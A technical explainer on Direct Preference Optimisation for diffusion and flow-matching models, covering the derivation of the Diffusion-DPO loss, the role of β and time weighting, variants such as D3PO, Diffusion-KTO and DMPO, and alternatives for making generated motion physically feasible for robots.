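# Direct Preference Optimisation for Physical Feasibility and Other Non-Text Objectives

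## Preference training and what changes when the output is not text

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a generative model on pairs of its outputs that a person or an instrument has ranked. Researchers designed it for language models in 2023 and have since applied it to models that produce human motion, 3D objects, robot actions and video, where the better output is often the one that obeys physics.

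A motion generator, for example, takes a line of text, such as a request for a person who walks forward and turns, and returns a few seconds of body movement. To put the clip on a robot, engineers use a tracking controller, a policy that makes a simulated or real robot follow a given motion as closely as physics allows. Some clips that look fine on screen make the robot fall over. Zhang, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMoDPO*, saw this happen in simulation with motions from two existing generators. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RL from Physical Feedback*, found that a simulated humanoid could follow only 43 to 48 percent of the motions their own generator produced before any physical training, depending on the test set and the simulator. A run failed if, at any moment, the body strayed more than half a metre on average from the intended motion or pitched over too far.

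Similar problems occur on real hardware. In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), a Unitree G1 humanoid followed 43 motions taken from generated videos. It waved and pointed reliably but often stumbled when a motion also included a turn. The researchers suspected that the motions were inaccurate or infeasible, but did not isolate the cause.

### From pairs to a loss

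A preference pair is two outputs for the same input, one marked as the winner and the other as the loser. To learn from such pairs, one needs a link between the choices, which are visible, and the quality behind them, which is not. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rate players from match results. Write $c$ for the input, $x^w$ for the winner, $x^l$ for the loser and $r(c,x)$ for the hidden quality, or reward, of output $x$. The model then gives the probability that the winner wins as

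$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two outputs with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward output is preferred 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 3, it is preferred 95 percent of the time. DPO depends on the fact that only this difference affects the probability, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

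Before DPO, the standard recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its users first fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then train the generator to score highly on it. Left to chase reward alone, the generator wanders off to outputs on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or settles on a few high-scoring answers and repeats them. RLHF therefore charges a price for distance from the reference model, which is the frozen copy of the generator from before preference training:

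$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(x \mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the generator in training, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

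Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that this problem has an exact solution on paper. The best possible generator $p^*$ is the reference model with every output reweighted by its reward:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big).$$

The term $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every output the model could ever produce, which is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the equation round and solve it for the reward:

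$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c).$$

The awkward term depends on the input and not on the output, so it is the same for winner and loser, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes their difference. What remains contains only probabilities under the two models. No separate reward model is left to train. Putting the generator $p_\theta$ in the place of $p^*$ and fitting it to the recorded choices gives the DPO loss. With $h_\theta(c,x)$ as shorthand for the logarithm of the ratio $p_\theta(x \mid c)\,/\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)$, it reads

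$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(c,x^w) - h_\theta(c,x^l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs with their inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $x$ for input $c$. The parameters θ are what training changes.
- $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)$ is the same probability under the reference model, which stays fixed.
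- $h_\theta(c,x)$, the logarithm of their ratio, measures how much more likely the output has become since training began. The loss uses it twice, for the winner $x^w$ and for the loser $x^l$.
- β sets how strongly such departures from the reference model count, and σ is the function defined above.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss drops to 0.22 with β = 1, but only to 0.63 with β = 0.1. With the smaller β, the model therefore has to move much further from the reference to reach the same loss. A weakness of the formula is that it depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so the loss can fall while the winner becomes less likely, provided that the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

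Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with larger changes for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. In their summarisation test, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written reference summaries in about 61 percent of comparisons, against 57 percent for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm then standard in RLHF. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

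DPO also uses less memory than classic RLHF. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two. But they also say that standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, is sensitive to wrong labels, and does poorly on inputs unlike its training data.

### Diffusion and flow-matching models

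Diffusion models now dominate the generation of images, video and 3D shapes, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024). They are trained to recover a sample, such as a recorded motion, after random noise has been mixed into it. In the common version, the network predicts the noise. The squared difference between the predicted and true noise is the denoising error, which measures how badly the model recovers the original sample. Training covers every noise level, from slight corruption to pure noise.

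A diffusion model generates a sample by starting with pure noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps, so that coarse structure appears first and detail later. A flow-matching model instead learns a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which a partly formed sample should move at each moment between noise and data. It generates a sample by starting with noise and following that velocity. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that both kinds of model rest on a velocity field, which is why preference methods for one can be adapted to the other with fairly small changes.

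The conditioning is the input that an output must follow, such as a text, an image, a target path for a hand, or a camera view. The network receives it at every step, together with the current noisy sample. Because the starting noise is random, two runs with the same conditioning produce different outputs. Preference training depends on this variation, which makes it possible to draw several candidates for a single input, rate them all, and pair a better one with a worse one without collecting new data.

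### Where the text recipe stops fitting

The DPO loss needs the probability of a finished output. This is easy to compute for a language model, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model handles. A diffusion model produces a finished motion through a chain of noisy intermediate versions, and a great many chains could end in the same motion. The motion's probability is the total over all of these chains, which is impractical to compute for every training pair. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that DPO, applied naively, would have to work on entire chains from noise to output. The diffusion form of the loss instead uses a bound in which the denoising error replaces the likelihood.

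This obstacle belongs to the type of model and not to motion as such. Yue and colleagues turned motion into a vocabulary of discrete codes and had a language model, LLaMA2-7B, write them one after another. Such a generator has a likelihood as easy to compute as that of a sentence, and the text loss would apply to it unchanged. (They trained it with a different method, the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO.)

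The source of the preference also changes. The loss has no term for who chose the winner, so Rafailov and colleagues (2023) could, in one experiment, use a sentiment classifier instead of a person to pick the more positive of two film-review continuations. In physical work, a simulator often replaces the classifier. A scorer is anything that rates outputs so that pairs can be formed, whether a simulator, a formula, a learned model or a person.

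A simulator is cheaper and more consistent than an annotator, but its consistency can weaken DPO's regularisation. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the weaker output sometimes wins, which keeps the estimated gap between the two outputs finite. If the scorer picks the same side every time, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap grows, and β restrains the model less than the derivation suggests. Liu and colleagues list overfitting to the preference data among DPO's limitations, and include a variant, Identity Preference Optimization, that adds a stronger regularisation term to counter it. A measurement also covers less than a human judgement. Someone comparing two clips will notice an arm passing through a chest without being asked to look for it, whereas a formula for foot sliding will not detect it.

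The last difference is in the training data. Ordinary training makes a model's outputs resemble its examples. A motion generator's examples are recorded positions and joint angles, with no record of friction, motor strength or the forces that kept the person upright, so resemblance can improve while feasibility gets worse. Yue and colleagues gave their generator ordinary fine-tuning on AMASS, a large motion-capture collection. The Fréchet distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated motions are from those of real ones, fell from 1.79 to 1.37, and the motions matched their text descriptions better. But the share that the simulated robot could follow dropped from 48 to 40 percent. On a second collection, CMU, that share dropped from 43 to 36 percent, but the distance to the real data grew. The evidence that resemblance can improve while feasibility gets worse therefore comes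 from one dataset and one generator.

### Realism, feasibility and task success

Visual realism is how convincing an output looks to a viewer. Physical feasibility is whether it obeys the physical constraints that apply to it, such as balance, contact, collision and joint limits. Task success is whether carrying it out achieves the goal given in the input. People often use one of these as a proxy for another, and each substitution fails differently.

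A motion can look natural and still be infeasible. The supporting foot may slide, the body may sink into the floor, or the joints may jitter faster than the hardware permits. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes these faults in animation-oriented methods. Reducing one of them does not guarantee that a robot can follow the motion. *Human2Humanoid* (2026) compares ways of transferring human motion to a robot's body, and the method with the least foot sliding on average had markedly lower tracking success on several hard motions. Near the joint limits, that method could make a joint snap from one position to another, which no controller could follow. *Movens-Zero* (2026) checks motions by running them under a controller, because keeping every pose within the robot's limits does not establish that the robot can perform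 the movement. Feasibility in this sense depends on the particular body and controller.

An output can also be feasible but useless. In *Hierarchical Intention-Aware Expressive Motion Generation for Humanoid Robots* (2025), a G1 robot executed every upper-body gesture it received, but some gestures no longer conveyed their intended meaning. When Yue and colleagues dropped the check against the text and trained only for trackability, the simulated robot could follow 99 percent of the motions on AMASS, but most of those motions consisted of standing still.

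The evidence on whether realism predicts task success is mixed. In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had video models generate clips of a robot arm doing household tasks, extracted the arm's path from each clip and ran it in a simulator. Two vision-language models rated the clips for physical plausibility, and their ratings had no correlation with task success (r = −0.03). However, the study covered only eleven model variants, and the result is largely due to one of them, LTX 2.3, which the vision-language models ranked first for plausibility but which came last in task success. Without LTX 2.3, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.5. Human raters put LTX 2.3 last for plausibility, and their ratings correlate with success at about 0.6 across all eleven variants. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using these two vision-language models as raters than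 against using visual plausibility to predict task success.

In the same experiment, the model that produced more feasible paths completed fewer of the tasks with two or more objects. With paths from Cosmos Policy, a video model built for robots, the arm reached 84 percent of its intermediate checkpoints but completed only 2.4 percent of the tasks. With paths from SeedDance 2.0, a general video generator, it reached 56 percent of the checkpoints and completed 21 percent of the tasks. Success without full feasibility also occurs. *WorldPhy* (2026), a benchmark of 13 world models (models that predict how a scene will develop) in robot settings, found that a video can show the instructed action and its outcome without being physically plausible throughout.

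Success rates in *Dream.exe* need to be corrected for measurement error before they are used to judge the videos. SeedDance 2.0 had the best overall rate, 16.5 percent, but even recordings of real simulator runs succeeded only 60.4 percent of the time under the same extraction process. With exact depth in place of estimated depth, those recordings reached 98.1 percent, so most of their failures came from depth estimation rather than the motion in the video.

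## The DPO loss for diffusion and flow models

Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models in 2023 as Diffusion-DPO. For each preference pair, the training code adds noise to both outputs, measures how well the model and the reference model remove it, and compares the four denoising errors. This avoids computing likelihoods or running the sampler. The derivation replaces the original problem with an easier one several times, losing something each time.

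### A reward for the whole path

Write $x_0$ for a finished output, $x_T$ for the pure noise it started from, and $x_{0:T}$ for the whole path between them, with $T$ the number of denoising steps. A diffusion model gives each step a probability $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$, so the probability of one complete path, unlike that of a finished output, is easy to write down as a product. Diffusion-DPO therefore attaches the reward to the path. In the version that Lai and colleagues set out, the problem becomes

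$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(c, x_{0:T})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)\big).$$

The algebra of ordinary DPO carries over, with paths in place of outputs. A dataset holds finished outputs and not paths, so the reward of an output is the average of $R$ over the paths that could have led to it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{path}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{paths}}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{0:T} \mid c)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{0:T} \mid c)}\right]\right)\right].$$

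The new penalty is stricter than the old one. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the divergence between two path distributions is an upper bound on the divergence between the output distributions. Two models that produce the same outputs by different paths have zero divergence under the old penalty but positive divergence under the new one. The new penalty therefore ties the model to the reference model's way of denoising as well as to its outputs.

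### Moving the average outside the log-sigmoid

The path loss is still impractical. Lai and colleagues give three reasons: there is generally no formula for the paths that end in a given output, the gradient would have to pass through the sampling of those paths, and every path has hundreds of steps to evaluate under both models.

If both models start from the same noise distribution, the log-ratio of a path is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps. Let $d_t$ be the winner's log-ratio at step $t$ minus the loser's:

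$$d_t = \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)}.$$

A sum over $T$ steps is $T$ times an average, so the argument of the sigmoid is $\beta T$ times the average of $d_t$. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, and Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function:

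$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta T\, \mathbb{E}[d_t]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(\beta T\, d_t)\big].$$

Training minimises the right-hand side, so it can use one randomly drawn step per pair instead of the whole path. This also introduces the factor $T$ in the final loss.

The bound can be loose. Suppose the argument is +3 at half of the steps and −3 at the other half. The average is zero, so the left side is 0.69, but the right side is 1.55. The path loss is low whenever the path as a whole favours the winner, but the bound is low only if every step does. According to Liu and colleagues, one of the main limitations of the basic method is this assumption that the same preference holds at every denoising step, although different steps settle different aspects of the output. A motion that lost because its ankles jitter may have the same overall plan as the winner, but the loss still trains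 the model to separate the two at the steps where the plan takes shape.

### Forward noising in place of the reverse path

The bound still needs noisy versions $x_t$ drawn from the model's own paths to $x_0$. Diffusion-DPO takes them from the forward process instead, the fixed noising procedure of ordinary diffusion training:

$$x_t = \sigma_t\,\epsilon + \alpha_t\,x_0.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, drawn separately for each number in the sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The constants $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the amounts of signal and noise. The subscript distinguishes the noise level $\sigma_t$ from the logistic function $\sigma$. A weighted sum now replaces a chain of network calls. The pairs also no longer have to come from the model being trained, because any finished output can be noised this way.

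Jensen's inequality gave an upper bound on the path loss for averages over the model's own paths. With forward noising instead, the result is no longer strictly an upper bound. The approximation is good as long as the model's denoising reverses the noising, which ordinary training is meant to achieve for samples like the training data. It is probably worse for outputs the model rarely produces, and it should get worse as preference training moves the model away from its starting point.

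### Four denoising errors

Given $x_0$ and $x_t$, the forward process has a Gaussian distribution for the previous step $x_{t-1}$, and the model's own step is Gaussian too. The average of the log-ratio then has an exact formula in terms of Kullback-Leibler divergences. When two Gaussians have the same variance, the divergence between them is proportional to the squared distance between their means, and here that distance is proportional to the error in the predicted noise. Writing $e_\theta = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$ for the model's denoising error and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's error on the same noisy sample, the loss becomes

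$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta T\, w(t)\,\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big].$$

- $\mathbb{E}$ averages over preference pairs, noise levels $t$ and noise draws.
- $e^w$ and $e^l$ are the errors on the noised winner and the noised loser.
- $w(t)$ is a weight for each noise level.
- The minus sign inside the sigmoid is there because a lower error stands for a higher likelihood.

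Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, write the loss in this form, with separate noise draws for winner and loser, and use it to train a 3D object generator. Lai and colleagues use the same draw for both, which makes the comparison less noisy. Their final simplified version also drops the log-sigmoid, so each pair keeps its full weight in the gradient however well the model already ranks it.

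The derivation gives $w(t)$ a specific form that depends on the noise schedule, but in practice it is usually set to a constant. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) recovers the usual loss only after approximating a noise-schedule factor as 1. A constant weight discards the relative weighting of noise levels that the path probabilities imply.

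Here is one pair worked through. Before training, the model and the reference are identical and the error is 0.100 on both the winner and the loser. The argument of the sigmoid is zero, and the loss is 0.693. After an update, the model's errors are 0.098 on the winner and 0.104 on the loser. With a combined factor $\beta T w$ of 500,

$$-500 \times \big[(0.098 - 0.100) - (0.104 - 0.100)\big] = -500 \times (-0.006) = 3.0.$$

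The sigmoid of the argument $z = 3.0$ is 0.953, and the loss is 0.049. The loss has fallen by 93 percent, although the winner's error fell by only 2 percent and the loser's rose by 4 percent. The loser's rise contributed two thirds of $z$, and the loss would be the same if both errors had risen, the winner's to 0.102 and the loser's to 0.108. A pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$, which starts at 0.5 and is 0.047 at $z = 3$, so this pair now has about a tenth of its initial weight.

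### Networks that predict something else

Some diffusion models predict noise, but many motion generators predict the clean sample directly, and flow-matching models predict a velocity. Given the noisy sample, each of these predictions determines the others, so the loss has the same form in all three cases and only the weight changes.

If a network predicts the clean sample as $\hat{x}_0$, solving the noising formula for the noise gives $\hat\epsilon = (x_t - \alpha_t \hat{x}_0)/\sigma_t$. The noise error is therefore the clean-sample error multiplied by the signal-to-noise ratio, $\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$.

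In rectified flow, the common straight-line version of flow matching, time runs from 0 (data) to 1 (noise), the noisy sample is $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and the target velocity is $v = \epsilon - x_0$. A predicted velocity $\hat v$ corresponds to the noise prediction $\hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\hat v$, so the squared noise error is $(1-t)^2$ times the squared velocity error.

| The network predicts | Error to put into the loss | Weight that matches $w(t)$ on the noise error |
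|---|---|---|
| Noise | $\lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$ | $w(t)$ |
| Clean sample | $\lVert x_0 - \hat{x}_\theta\rVert^2$ | $w(t)\,\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$ |
| Velocity (straight-line flow) | $\lVert v - v_\theta\rVert^2$ | $w(t)\,(1-t)^2$ |

The last column is easy to overlook, but ignoring it has large effects. On the straight-line schedule, the signal-to-noise ratio is 81 at $t = 0.1$ and 1/81 at $t = 0.9$. The weight on samples at $t = 0.9$ relative to those at $t = 0.1$ is therefore 6,561 times as large with a constant weight on the clean-sample error as with a constant weight on the noise error. With a constant weight on the velocity error, it is 81 times as large as with the noise error. Coarse structure forms at high noise and detail at low noise, so two teams that both report "Diffusion-DPO with constant weight" may be training different aspects of the output.

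The derivation above does not apply to a flow-matching sampler that follows the velocity exactly, because such a sampler has no randomness after the first draw of noise and its steps are not Gaussian. The derivation does apply to a random sampler that passes through the same distributions at every noise level, so the loss for a flow model uses the probabilities of a process that the user may never run. *DSO* (Li, Zheng and colleagues) writes its loss for noise prediction but applies it to TRELLIS, a rectified-flow model. Anyone repeating such work has to check in the code which error goes into the loss.

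### What β does

At the optimum, β controls how far the model moves from the reference, because it divides the reward in the factor $\exp(R/\beta)$. If the reference model produces two outputs equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. Lai and colleagues add that a small β reduces diversity and can make training unstable or prone to reward exploitation, while a large β keeps the outputs varied but limits the gain in reward.

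In a short training run, a model may move further with a large β than with a small one, although the theory of the optimum predicts the opposite. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* gives the gradient of the loss, which contains β as a factor. The sigmoid contributes 0.5 at the first step, so doubling β doubles the gradient. A large β therefore moves the model quickly at first, but each pair soon stops contributing much to the gradient, because a small difference in errors is enough to saturate the sigmoid. With a combined factor of 5,000, the sigmoid's argument reaches 3 at a difference of 0.0006, while with a factor of 50 it takes a difference of 0.06.

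The gradient effect matters most when the loss also has a supervised term, which trains the model to reproduce the winners. Suppose this term is the winner's denoising error with a weight of 1. In the worked example, the preference loss initially pushes the winner's error down with a gradient of 500 × 0.5 = 250, compared with 1 from the supervised term. The preference gradient is still 24 times as large when the argument reaches 3, and the two are equal only at about 6.2. Raising β without raising the supervised weight therefore weakens the supervised term relative to the preference loss for most of the early training. The Adam optimiser rescales gradients by their recent size, which hides the effect of β when the preference loss is used alone. When both terms are present, Adam rescales their sum, so the ratio between them does not change.

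Published values of β cannot be compared directly. Li, Xu and colleagues merge $T$ and $w(t)$ into β and report values of 2,000, 6,000 and 100 for three image generators, while *DSO* keeps the three factors separate in its formula. With $T$ = 1,000 and $w$ = 1, a β of 0.5 in the separate notation is equivalent to 500 in the merged one. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the error. The formulas use a squared norm, which sums over every number in the sample, but code may take the mean instead. For a compressed image of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, the two differ by a factor of 16,384. Noise, clean-sample and velocity errors also differ by the factors in the table. The typical size of the sigmoid's argument after a fixed number of updates is a better basis for comparison, because it already includes all of these choices.

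The time weight also acts as a separate β at each noise level. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* that too small a weight at some noise levels weakens the regularisation there and can make the model degenerate.

### Variants and the problems they address

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* that DPO on a full path of 20 to 50 intermediate images would take more than 100 GB of GPU memory. To reduce this, their method, D3PO, treats each denoising step as a separate decision and applies a DPO loss to one step at a time. It uses the steps the model actually took, so it avoids the forward-noising approximation, but it needs stored generation runs and cannot learn from images made elsewhere.

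D3PO makes two assumptions of its own. The first is that if the final image wins, every step on its path is better than the corresponding step on the losing path. The second is that the normalising term can be left out of the formula for the best policy. Ordinary DPO can drop this term because the winner and loser share an input, which makes the terms cancel, but two D3PO paths share a state only at the start, so the terms may not cancel at later steps.

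Yang and colleagues used a scorer, as physical work does, to decide which of two images won. The score was either file size or an aesthetic score, and D3PO performed nearly as well as methods that trained on the reward values themselves. In a separate test with human feedback, raters compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred D3PO's images in 55.7 percent of cases, the original model's in 14.7 percent, and those from a model fine-tuned on the preferred images in 11 percent.

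Pairs can be inconvenient when the natural label is yes or no. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) introduces Diffusion-KTO, which needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each output. The method takes β times the log-ratio at one denoising step, subtracts a reference point estimated from unrelated samples in the batch, flips the sign for bad outputs, and maximises a utility function of the result. The sigmoid worked best of the utility functions they tried. It flattens for large gains and large losses, so samples far from the reference point have little influence. Direct reward optimisation, which *DSO* introduces, also works from single outputs.

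Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues took their labels from existing pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2, a collection of human choices between generated images. They counted any image that had won at least once as good, which gave 237,530 good and 690,538 bad images. Against Diffusion-DPO, the method's images won 78 percent of comparisons when scored by ImageReward, a learned preference model, but only 52 percent when scored by another, HPS v2.

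*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) instead uses whole lists of outputs and their reward values, which contain more information than a pair. A pair from a simulator shows which of two motions was better, but not whether the difference was a millimetre or a fall.

Two further methods change what the loss aims at. Diffusion training already teaches a model to match the "score", which here means the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more probable, not a scorer's rating. According to *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025), DSPO treats "people prefer this" as one more condition on the output and trains the model to match a score adjusted for it, so fine-tuning has the same form as pretraining. The paper's own method, DDSPO, addresses the assumption that one label suits every step. It draws the winning and losing denoising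 steps from two different policies, so that there is a contrast at each step and not only between finished outputs.

DMPO, short for Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization, is the method of Li, Xu and colleagues. They show that Diffusion-DPO, extended to many samples per input, minimises the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence from the ideal generator to the trained one. This divergence punishes the model for missing anything that the ideal generator would produce, so a model of limited capacity spreads itself thinly over all of it. DMPO minimises the reverse divergence, which punishes the model for producing what the ideal generator would not, and the model concentrates on the main cluster of good outputs. With $u$ for the same sigmoid argument as in Diffusion-DPO and α for a small constant, its loss is

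$$\sigma(u)\log\frac{\sigma(u)}{1-\alpha} + \sigma(-u)\log\frac{\sigma(-u)}{\alpha}.$$

This loss reaches its minimum at $u = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is 4.6 for α = 0.01. The Diffusion-DPO loss has no such minimum, so a finite target should help when a simulator always picks the same side of a pair. However, Li, Xu and colleagues tested only image generation and editing. Their derivation also relies on Jensen's inequality, which requires a convex function, but this loss is convex only on an interval. For α = 0.01 the interval begins at about −0.4, and the argument at single noise levels can easily fall below that.

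DMPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO is smaller on stronger base models. On Pick-a-Pic prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, DMPO raised the score from PickScore, a learned image-scoring model, by 0.0099, while Diffusion-DPO raised it by 0.0040. On the larger SDXL, DMPO's gain was 0.0061 and Diffusion-DPO's was 0.0053.

Kang and colleagues measured the implicit reward, which is how much lower the model's denoising error is than the reference model's. They found that its size varies greatly between noise levels and is smallest in the early, high-noise steps. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a constant weight on the noise error gives little influence to the steps that form coarse structure. They therefore sample those steps more often in training and give them a larger weight.

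They also let the reference model follow the model being trained. Replacing it every 32 updates without a limit ruined the images, so they freeze it once it has moved a set distance from the original. Together, the changes raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate against the untrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 69 to 79 percent on Pick-a-Pic prompts. Diffusion-KTO and DSPO gained about one percentage point or less.

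Plain supervised fine-tuning on the winners reached 77 percent in the same comparison, level with DSPO and well above unmodified Diffusion-DPO. This is probably because stronger models than Stable Diffusion 1.5 made many of the images in Pick-a-Pic, so copying the winners was already an improvement. With SDXL as the base model, Li, Xu and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO raised ImageReward from 0.51 to 0.76, while supervised fine-tuning raised it only to 0.58. When a generator supplies its own pairs, as is common in physical work, the winners are no better than its best outputs, so the Stable Diffusion 1.5 results are a poor guide.

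*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) addresses overfitting. In a toy problem with eight clusters of points, half of them marked good, Diffusion-DPO collapsed onto part of the good region when training went on too long. The paper proposes training only briefly and applying the preference during sampling. At each denoising step, the sampler takes the reference model's prediction and adds a multiple of the difference between the trained model's prediction and the reference's. The user can then set the strength of the preference after training, but each step requires running two networks. A second version trains one copy of the model on winners and another on losers with the ordinary denoising loss, then adds the difference between their predictions to the base model's, which requires three networks. The paper reports higher rewards, more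 diversity and images statistically closer to real ones than with Diffusion-DPO, again for text-to-image models only.

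## Choosing between DPO and other ways to enforce a physical requirement

DPO is one of several ways to make a generator produce physically feasible outputs. A team with a simulator can also correct each output while the model generates it, fine-tune the model on outputs that pass the simulator's check, backpropagate through the score, or use reinforcement learning on fresh samples. The options differ mainly in how often the simulator runs and whether it runs during training or every time someone uses the model.

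### Correcting outputs during generation

*PhysDiff* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2022) puts a simulator inside the sampler and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. A motion diffusion model estimates the finished motion at every denoising step. At selected steps, PhysDiff uses a tracking controller to make a simulated body imitate this estimate, then continues denoising from the body's actual motion. The simulator does not have to be differentiable.

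They tested this on MDM, a text-to-motion generator, and measured physical error as the sum of ground penetration, floating and foot sliding. This error fell from 31.6 to 4.1 millimetres, and the Fréchet distance to real motions also improved, from 0.544 to 0.433.

The best compromise was to apply the simulator corrections at the last four of 50 denoising steps. More corrections kept lowering the physical error, but beyond a certain number the motions looked less real and matched their texts less well. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the early estimates cause this. These estimates are close to the average of the training data, a body that glides along with hardly any limb movement. Imitating that in a simulator pushes the sample away from real motion. Simulating only the finished motion did not work either. If the gait was wrong, the body could lose its balance, and repeated passes made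 the result worse.

PhysDiff runs its simulator each time it generates a motion, which increased the time for a single motion from 19.6 to 51.6 seconds and for a batch of 256 from 280 to 471 seconds. Its controller can also apply residual forces, which are outside pushes that steady the body or replace the support of a missing chair. A real robot would not have these forces, so a low physical error in PhysDiff does not establish that a robot could perform the motion.

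### Fine-tuning on outputs that pass

The simplest training method is to generate many outputs, simulate them and continue ordinary training on those that pass. Liu and colleagues describe it as likelihood training with a weight of 1 for samples above a reward threshold and 0 for the rest. Any program can compute the score. The simulator runs once per candidate, before training, and generation afterwards takes the same amount of compute as before.

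When a model is trained only on its passing outputs, the training signal gets weaker as the model improves. If a fraction $q$ of the outputs pass, a perfect fit to the filtered data makes each passing output $1/q$ times as likely. That doubles its probability when half of the outputs pass, but raises it by only 11 percent when 90 percent do. The loss also has no term that directly penalises failing outputs. Inputs with few passing samples contribute few examples, so the filtered data over-represent easy requests.

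Zhang and colleagues tested a close relative of this method by switching off the DPO term in PhysMoDPO and training on the same winners. They measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is lower in smoother motion. With the generator MotionStreamer, training on winners alone raised jerk in simulation from 46.8 to 48.3, while the version with DPO lowered it to 43.6. With OmniControl, which started at 115, winners alone brought it down to 93 and DPO to 62. Copying winners therefore helped where there was a lot to fix, but DPO did better in both cases. (*DSO* includes a similar comparison for 3D objects.)

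### Back-propagating through the score

If the score is a differentiable function of the output, training can follow its gradient. The gradient shows how to change every number in the output, which is far more information than a single rating, so this approach needs fewer samples than reinforcement learning. But the gradient has to pass back through the denoising steps, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Liu and colleagues describe some methods that avoid this by scoring a one-step estimate of the finished output, and others that train only a small adapter and recompute intermediate values as needed. They also warn of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the images get worse.

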